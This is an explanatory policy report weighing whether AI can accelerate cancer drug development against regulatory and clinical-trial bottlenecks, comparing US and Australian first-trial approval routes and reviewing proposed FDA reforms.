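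General-purpose models have begun to produce hypotheses that hold up in the laboratory. In October 2025, Google and Yale described a model made by training one of Google's language models on gene activity in single cells. It predicted that the drug silmitasertib would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system when a low level of an immune signal was present, and experiments on human cells confirmed this. This is a small example of the reasoning Amodei expects from a "virtual biologist". The prediction was tested only in cells in a dish, so the result can't show how well such a model predicts a drug's effects in patients.

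Access to the strongest models has been another problem. The computer scientist Emma Pierson writes in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* that Anthropic at first prevented its Fable 5 model from answering most basic questions about biology because the company was worried about biological weapons. This made the model less useful to cancer researchers than earlier, weaker models. Anthropic called the restriction temporary.

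Transformer adds two practical objections to the idea that AI could run the missing experiments. Scientists usually have to kill a cell to measure what is inside it, so they can't watch the same tumour cell evolve. And Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company working on ageing, says that robots still struggle with laboratory work that requires small adjustments by hand. A powerful AI might solve both problems, since Amodei expects it to invent better measurement methods and better machines. But it couldn't speed up an experiment that measures how long something lasts, such as Kimmel's example of a primate's lifespan.

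### Javorsky's case against waiting for superintelligence

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, made a broader argument in a March 2026 essay on AI and cancer. Like Teslo, she thinks that AI is useful in medicine but that a lack of intelligence is not the main thing holding medicine back. Her institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, so she has a stake in showing that medicine doesn't need it.

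In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky says that AI does well where researchers have large, carefully labelled datasets, such as mammograms or compounds with known side effects. She points out that small companies and universities built most of these tools, not the companies trying to build superintelligence. In her view, those companies use the success of these narrow tools to support a promise about something quite different.

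One of her two main reasons to doubt the promise is that intelligence has already grown without producing more cures. She says the time it takes medical knowledge to double has fallen from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by some estimates, yet the number of new treatments has stayed flat. This is weak evidence, because the 73-day figure was a doctor's 2011 forecast for 2020, and a doubling in published findings isn't a doubling in intelligence. Amodei's argument also concerns a handful of brilliant discoveries, such as CRISPR, which more routine papers would not replace. She makes a better point when she says that there are already more scientists than laboratories can support. If experiments are scarce, extra AI scientists will have to wait for the same equipment.

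Her other reason is that biology has no first principles comparable to the equations that physicists can give an AI. She adds that even with the whole Earth covered in computer chips, nobody could simulate a minute of a person's biology from physics. That is probably true, but AI doesn't have to work that way. AlphaFold learned from examples to predict a protein's shape without simulating how its atoms fold into place. Without equations, AI needs examples, which leads back to Teslo's argument about data.

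Javorsky is separately concerned that hope for a future cure is drawing money away from research that would help patients now. She compares more than $540 billion of spending on AI in 2026 with the US National Cancer Institute's budget of $7.2 billion. The comparison leaves out what drug companies spend on cancer, and most of the AI money would not otherwise have gone to medicine. Still, a small fraction of the difference would pay for a great many learning trials.

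### What the experts expect

Pierson carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of cancer, and Amodei was her mentor when she was a student. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, for much the same reasons as Teslo, and writes that most of the experts in a survey she recently advised on share her doubts.

She doesn't name the survey, but it is almost certainly the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks 339 specialists for forecasts. Pierson co-wrote its first report. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked what share of US sales of newly approved drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. The median expert said 1.6 percent in 2027, 5 percent in 2030 and 25 percent in 2040. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 45 percent for 2040. A quarter of the experts said 10 percent or less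 for 2040, and another quarter said 50 percent or more.

The survey supports Pierson's claim that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, but it barely covers cancer. The closest question described a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI would develop new cures for cancer by itself, among other things. The average expert gave that scenario a 23 percent chance. The panel consists mainly of computer scientists, economists and people in industry and policy, so few are likely to have run a clinical trial.

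The drug question also has a peculiar definition, which counts only drugs whose discovery depended on AI abilities that did not exist before the end of 2022. A strict reading would exclude both rentosertib and zasocitinib, which were already in human trials by then. And the answers can't settle the dispute between Teslo and Amodei, because some forecasters assumed a length for trials, which is what the two disagree about. One forecaster assumed that trials take ten years, which Amodei would reject, and reasoned that because 9 percent of drugs entering trials were AI-discovered, slightly more than 9 percent of new drugs would be AI-discovered a decade later.

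Panel members have since become more optimistic about AI in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. Their median date for AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work was still 2050. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a later round of forecasts about what would happen if AI advanced rapidly, including more than a million fewer deaths from disease and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. So at least part of the panel's disagreement with Amodei is about when powerful AI will arrive rather than what it could do for health.

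There is less disagreement about today's systems, since even Teslo and Javorsky expect AI to produce better drug candidates. Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising* reports a survey of people in the drug industry in which only 15 percent said that AI was already transforming research, though three-quarters expected it to transform drug discovery by 2030. The trials now under way should show within a few years whether these systems' good results in Phase I will carry over to Phase II, which is still an open question.

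The dispute over future systems is whether a powerful AI could invent tests that predict results in people well enough to replace many trials. Teslo's article doesn't address this possibility directly, and results from today's models can't rule it out. But scientists would have to check any new test against what happens in patients before they could trust it. Amodei's virtual biologist would therefore need many small, quick trials in people, especially in its first few years. Teslo also wants regulators to allow such trials.

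## Would changing the rules make trials faster?

New rules could bring forward a drug's first dose in the United States by perhaps 6 to 12 months. They would do much less to shorten the years of testing that follow, unless regulators also accepted weaker evidence or earlier measurements. Teslo wants reforms that let companies start first trials sooner, while Amodei wants regulators to prepare for drugs and methods that he thinks will need less testing.

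### Two routes to a first dose

Once the makers of the heart tablet have chosen a molecule, they have to manufacture it to a documented standard, test it in animals and describe the results in an IND. According to IFP's *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026), INDs range from a few hundred to a few thousand pages. Once the IND is submitted, the FDA has 30 days to object. Many ethics boards wait for the FDA to finish before starting their own review, and each hospital negotiates its own contract with the sponsor.

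Most first trials in Australia follow a simpler route, the Clinical Trial Notification (CTN) scheme. According to Clinical Leader (2025), a trade publication, the sponsor first gets approval from an ethics committee, then notifies the national regulator, which does not review the protocol again. The table draws on IFP's comparison and on *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a roadmap from HHS, the FDA's parent department.

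| Step | United States (IND) | Australia (CTN) |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing evidence | A full section of the IND | A summary for the ethics committee |
| Animal evidence | Safety, and usually signs of benefit too | Safety |
| Scientific review | FDA, 30 days | Ethics committee, as little as 3 to 4 weeks |
| Ethics review | Separate, often afterwards | Same committee, same time |
| Hospital contracts | Negotiated one by one | Standard agreement |
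| Changes to the protocol | FDA and every ethics board | Ethics committee |

IFP attributes most of the difference in speed to the manufacturing work that companies do before they apply to the FDA. The FDA's 30-day review explains little of it. US law holds every drug to the same basic manufacturing standard. The FDA allows a lighter version for Phase I, but describes it so vaguely that companies do far more than required. For example, many fully validate their laboratory tests, although the FDA doesn't formally require this before a first trial. Australia exempts Phase I drugs from the standard altogether.

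HHS and drug sponsors disagree about who causes the extra work. HHS says sponsors misunderstand the requirements. Some submit more than six months of data on how well a drug keeps in storage, when FDA guidance asks only for enough to cover the trial. Sponsors told IFP that FDA reviewers typically insist on several months. Either way, a new law may achieve little if reviewers and companies don't change their habits.

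The same is true of changes to a trial that has already begun. IFP cites a finding by the Tufts drug development centre that an amendment takes an average of 260 days from when someone sees the need for it to the last approval. IFP says sponsors have to wait for the FDA's feedback, but HHS notes that they often wait when they don't have to. The FDA plans an online tracker to show sponsors when it has reviewed an amendment and has no objections.

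### Is Australia twice as fast?

Teslo writes that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug "about two times faster" than American ones, and attributes the figure to informal interviews with industry leaders. IFP estimates in more detail that a typical company takes 26.5 months to get from choosing a molecule to the first dose in the United States and 19 months in Australia, which would make the American route 1.4 times as long.

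Australia's lead is larger if the wait is counted from when the application is ready. The American company waits 30 days for the FDA, then about six months for ethics approval and contracts by IFP's estimate, or up to 13 months according to HHS. HHS says trials in Australia can begin within 70 days of the final protocol. The American wait is therefore about three times as long in a typical case and about six times as long in a bad one. Teslo's figure falls between the results of the two ways of counting.

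None of these numbers comes from following similar drugs through both systems. IFP relied largely on interviews with executives and investors who had used both. It also published Teslo's osteoporosis case study and campaigns for much the same reforms as she does, so its estimate is not an independent check on hers. The most solid American figure comes from HHS, which reports an average of 380 days between a company's request for a first meeting with the FDA and its IND, with a range of almost 700 days. But companies spend much of that time on laboratory work, so it would be wrong to compare the figure with Australia's 70 days.

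Australia's lead also applies only to early trials. In Friends of Cancer Research's survey of pivotal cancer trials, the trials opened at their first American hospital about six months before their first hospital elsewhere.

Even for early trials, the effect on learning would be modest. After choosing a molecule, a company needs 26.5 months to reach the first dose, then typically about 31 months to finish a Phase I and a Phase II trial. Starting trials the Australian way would shorten this round by 13 percent, from about 57 months to 50. Researchers who had to learn from each drug before starting the next would complete 2.4 rounds in ten years instead of 2.1. Teslo is right that AI models need data from people sooner, but most of the wait for those data comes after the first dose.

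### Cost and safety

IFP says that Phase I trials cost roughly 28 percent less in Australia before tax incentives, and that companies without revenue can also reclaim 43.5 percent of their spending. A trial that cost $3 million in the United States would cost $2.16 million in Australia, or about $1.2 million after the rebate. Australian taxpayers fund more than half of that saving, and the United States would not get that part by copying the approval process.

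Time is worth more to a small company than the trial costs. According to IFP, a typical start-up has about two years of cash and spends $2 million a month. Reaching the first dose seven and a half months sooner would save such a company $15 million, if its spending stayed the same. A company close to running out of money might survive only because it got its first results in time.

Australia's safety record is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than reformers suggest. The country has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006, and IFP reports no evidence that they were less safe than American ones. However, disasters in first trials are so rare that a real difference could go unnoticed. If one trial in 10,000 ended in disaster, 18,000 trials would produce about two disasters. At twice the risk they would produce about four, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

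Review by a national regulator has not always prevented such disasters either. The British regulator had authorised the 2006 trial in London in which six healthy men suffered organ failure within a day of receiving an antibody called TGN1412. The French regulator had authorised the 2016 trial in Rennes in which a volunteer died after taking several doses of an oral drug called BIA 10-2474.

### Notification as the default

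Teslo proposes that the United States require only notification for most first trials of small-molecule drugs, which are ordinary chemical compounds such as the heart tablet. Accredited ethics boards with more scientific expertise would take over reviewing the science and the animal data. The FDA could still inspect and halt trials, and could intervene before they start for high-risk products such as new kinds of gene therapy.

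This would remove a duplicate review, which is the problem Teslo emphasises, but the FDA's part of that review takes only 30 days. Most of the time saved would have to come from companies doing less preparation. If no FDA reviewer could stop the first trial, companies might skip months of work that they now do in case a reviewer asks for it. Some of that work would only be postponed, because companies would still need an IND to run Phase II in the United States. But about half of all programmes end in Phase I, and their sponsors would never have to do the work.

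Her choice of small molecules is cautious, but it limits the benefit. IFP's worst examples of delay come from biological drugs and cell therapies, for which a new laboratory test can take six months to a year to develop and validate. Ordinary tablets are easier to make and characterise, so their makers would probably save less time. The restriction wouldn't have excluded every dangerous drug, because the drug tested in Rennes was a small molecule.

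Australia has a different way of deciding which trials its regulator reviews in full. Those trials go through a second scheme. *The Regulatory Environment for Cell Therapies in Australia* puts the review at 30 to 50 working days, not counting pauses for questions, and calls the scheme by its old name, CTX. The sponsor chooses a route first, but an ethics committee that lacks the expertise to judge a trial can send it to the regulator. An American version could use the same safeguard for an unusual small molecule.

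Critics could reasonably object to who would do the reviewing. Some American ethics boards are for-profit companies, and sponsors pay for their reviews, so a board that rejected too many trials might lose customers. FDA reviewers also see confidential results from competing companies, so they may know that a similar compound damaged the liver when an ethics board does not. Teslo's plan keeps the FDA's power to halt a trial, but a halt would have come too late for the six men in London. Accreditation could deal with the boards' conflict of interest, and requiring the FDA to warn boards about similar drugs could deal with their lack of information.

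Companies can also use the Australian system already by running their trials there. North American biotech companies sponsor 42 percent of Phase I cancer trials in Australia, according to IFP. American reform would mainly help companies that can't easily run a trial abroad. Reform would matter more if AI produced many more new drugs, since Australia, with about 27 million people, could not test them all.

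### What governments have changed

In June 2026, HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer, a set of reforms openly modelled in part on Australia's system. The main one is a pilot for faster INDs, which the FDA (2026) launched on 15 September. Outside institutions, such as university hospitals and research contractors, will help companies prepare their applications, and FDA staff will review each part as it arrives instead of waiting for the whole file. Companies had until 30 October to apply, and BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reported that the first INDs would follow in 2027, so there are no results yet.

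Under the pilot, the FDA still decides whether each trial may begin, so it is not a notification scheme. IFP supports the pilot but worries that the outside institutions could add another layer of review. In its *Public Comments submitted to FDA* (2026), the MRCT Center, a research centre at Harvard, similarly warned of extra complexity, cost and conflicts of interest. Drug companies wanted the FDA to explain the institutions' role more clearly, according to RAPS's *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot*.

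The National Center for Health Research, a non-profit group, opposed the pilot altogether. It argues in *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* that the FDA has not shown its review to be a major cause of delay, and that reviewers paid by sponsors would weaken oversight when participants know least about the risks. IFP agrees with the first point but concludes instead that the FDA should reform everything around the review. The concern about oversight would apply more strongly to Teslo's plan, which would give the paid reviewers the final say.

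According to IFP, a true notification scheme would need legislation from Congress, because the FDA has no clear authority to rely on another institution's judgement. Congress would also have to exempt early trials from the manufacturing law. Using AI inside the FDA would not replace these changes. The agency had separately asked for ideas on using AI in its existing process, but the law firm Cooley argues in *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) that no efficiency gained that way can close the gap with Australia and China. Teslo takes a similar view of AI's effect on trials.

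Other American changes affect later stages:

- **Ethics review.** The FDA is considering a rule that a single board must review a trial for all of its hospitals. Federally funded research already works this way.
- **Number of trials.** A revised draft guidance explains how many drugs can win approval with one large trial plus supporting evidence. Most approvals in 2024 already rested on one trial, so this mainly confirms existing practice. It will also save more money than time, because companies often run their two Phase III trials side by side, as Takeda did with zasocitinib.
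- **Review for approval.** In October 2025, the FDA chose nine companies for reviews lasting one to two months, as Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA announces first-round recipients of national priority voucher program*, reported. A company can qualify by making its drug in the United States or charging less for it, so the scheme does not single out drugs that work unusually well.

Britain has moved in the same direction with regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026. Under them, the regulator and an ethics committee review one application together. Britain also has a notification route, but only for low-risk trials in the later phases, when doctors already know a good deal about the drug. Australia allows notification in every phase, including the first trials of a drug in people.

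China began its reforms earlier, in 2015, and added more in September 2025, when its regulator opened a 30-working-day review for some innovative drugs. HHS says applicants must commit to starting their trials within 12 weeks. China's share of the world's Phase I trials passed that of the United States in 2021. But rules are only part of the explanation. HHS also reports that Chinese companies get from early discovery to an IND 50 to 70 percent faster than companies elsewhere, and most of that stage is laboratory work. China also lets doctors start some trials of cell and gene therapies on their own initiative, with some loss of oversight and quality.

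### What Amodei wants from regulators

Amodei set out his own proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, four months after Teslo's article appeared. He wants stricter regulation of AI itself but worries that medical regulators will be too slow. He expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, with larger effects and fewer side effects, as well as new kinds of treatment. Without reform, he writes, these will "jam or overload" the system, much as he had told Patel. He says a drug now spends 7 to 8 years in that system, and he does not repeat his earlier figure of one year.

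Amodei accepts that larger effects would shorten some trials under today's rules. He also wants regulators to decide now what would persuade them to accept AI in place of certain experiments, so that they can adopt the methods as soon as they work. He asks them to create more flexible forms of accelerated approval for treatments that "work really well out of the blue", and not to meet those treatments with "excessive skepticism". He adds that he does not want "snake-oil drugs".

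The methods he lists would save time at different points. Predicting toxic effects would let companies skip tests in a second animal species and give the first dose sooner. The FDA has already begun to move this way, issuing draft guidance on alternatives to animal tests in March 2026. Better dose predictions would reduce the number of groups in a Phase II trial, and simulated comparison patients would reduce the number of people to recruit. Only new surrogate endpoints would shorten each patient's time in a trial.

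His complaint about scepticism has some basis in arithmetic. Suppose half of the drugs entering Phase III are effective, which is close to today's success rate. A standard trial passes 90 percent of effective drugs and 2.5 percent of ineffective ones. Out of 1,000 drugs, 450 effective ones and about 12 ineffective ones pass, so 97 percent of the drugs that pass are effective.

If AI raised the share of drugs that work to 90 percent, regulators could give each useless drug a 22.5 percent chance of passing, and 97 percent of the drugs that passed would still work. By the formula for counting events, a trial held to that looser standard would need 60 percent fewer. The heart trial that took almost four years with 5,000 patients would take about 19 months. Teslo's point that confidence in a drug does not shorten its trial is true only if the standard of proof stays the same, and Amodei is asking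 regulators to change it.

Anyone proposing a looser standard of evidence for AI-designed drugs would need a good answer to three difficulties. First, nobody can know that 90 percent of these drugs work until many of them have finished trials under the current standard, and none had been approved by August 2026. Second, a looser standard would attract worse drugs, because a useless drug would have more than a one-in-five chance of passing, compared with one in forty today. Third, the calculation covers only the drugs' benefits. A trial with 60 percent fewer events would usually involve fewer patients or less time, so it would reveal fewer harms.

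Transformer presents Teslo as an opponent of this kind of reform. It says that she wants more and faster early trials while Amodei wants lighter trial requirements, though both want better endpoints. They do differ in emphasis, but Teslo's article came out four months before Amodei's essay, so it can't be a reply, and in it she doesn't argue against lighter requirements for drugs with very large effects. Her own plan would also lighten the requirements for first trials, at least the paperwork. Amodei's proposals for medicine don't cover ethics boards, hospital contracts or permission to start, the obstacles Teslo most wants to remove. Regulators could adopt both sets of proposals because they don't conflict.

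### Matching the evidence to the doubt

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, published in August 2026, law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi, a developer of biological drugs, propose a test for when regulators should ask for less. Regulators should state the uncertainty that each major requirement is meant to resolve. They should accept a validated model, laboratory data or a small study if it can resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial when only a trial could.

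They give biosimilars, which are near copies of existing biological drugs, as a case where regulators can often drop a trial. Chemists can compare the copy with the original so precisely that a trial of its benefits may add almost nothing. Niazi has long argued for dropping these trials, and as a developer he could gain from the change, but the reasoning is sound. Their contrasting example is a drug for Alzheimer's disease that acts on a target nobody has tested in people. They argue that only a trial can show whether such a drug benefits patients, however strongly an AI model predicts that it will.

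The two osteoporosis drugs discussed earlier show how the test would work and where it would fail. Entera Bio's tablet contains a drug that patients have injected for more than twenty years, so the main doubt is whether the tablet has the same effect on bone. A short trial measuring bone density can resolve that doubt. Odanacatib was new, and Merck needed a large trial to discover that it caused strokes. If regulators had listed their doubts about the drug in advance, they might well have left out strokes. A rule that ties each requirement to a known uncertainty also needs to allow for unknown ones, which for a new kind of drug means giving it to many people for a long time.

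Epstein and Niazi partly provide for this. They want monitoring to continue after approval and companies to test their models against real patients' outcomes, not against other models. They would also let reviewers see a model's training data, assumptions and known failures. Those conditions are compatible with Amodei's request that regulators set standards now and would make his proposals safer.

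### Which delays could new rules remove?

The table separates the delays that rules cause from those they only affect. The first three come before the first dose.

| Delay | Typical length | What new rules could do |
|---|---|---|
| Extra manufacturing work | 6 to 9 months (IFP) | Remove or postpone most of it |
| FDA review of the IND | 30 days | Remove it |
| Ethics review and contracts | 6 months (IFP) to 13 (HHS) | Run them in parallel and standardise them |
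| Recruitment | 16 months | Help a little, for instance by protecting the benefits of patients paid to take part |
| Treatment and follow-up | Weeks to years | Nothing, unless regulators accept earlier measurements or weaker evidence |
| FDA review for approval | 10 months | Cut it to 1 or 2 months |

By IFP's and IQVIA's typical figures, a drug takes a little over 12 years from the choice of a molecule to approval. Starting trials the way Australia does would save seven and a half months, and a two-month final review would save about eight, for a total of about 11 percent. If simpler ethics reviews and contracts also took four months each off the start of Phase II and Phase III, the total would rise to 16 percent. That would be worthwhile, since AI has so far saved much less, but it falls far short of the official hope, reported in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational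 New Drug Pilot Program* (2026), that Operation TrialBlazer could halve the time it takes to run trials in the United States.

Experience also suggests that a faster regulator does not guarantee faster development. OpenAI's policy paper *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (April 2026) reports that the FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. Yet the average time in trials rose from 83.1 months in 2008–13 to 89.8 in 2014–18. OpenAI concludes that trials are the bottleneck, but it does not ask for changes to the rules for approving drugs. It wants governments to open up medical data, give researchers access to advanced AI, train scientists and pay for more laboratory and trial capacity. The first two would create business for OpenAI. More trial capacity would address a problem that neither Teslo's notification scheme nor Amodei's new standards would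 solve, because a hospital with too few research staff can't start a trial sooner just because it has permission.

Faster permission would matter most for treatments made for a single patient. Nobody can test such a treatment in a large trial, so nearly all the delay comes before the first dose. In early 2025, doctors treated a baby known as KJ with a gene-editing therapy that a team had designed for his mutation in six months. IFP reports that the scientists who made it doubt they can do the same for many other patients under manufacturing rules written for commercial drugs.
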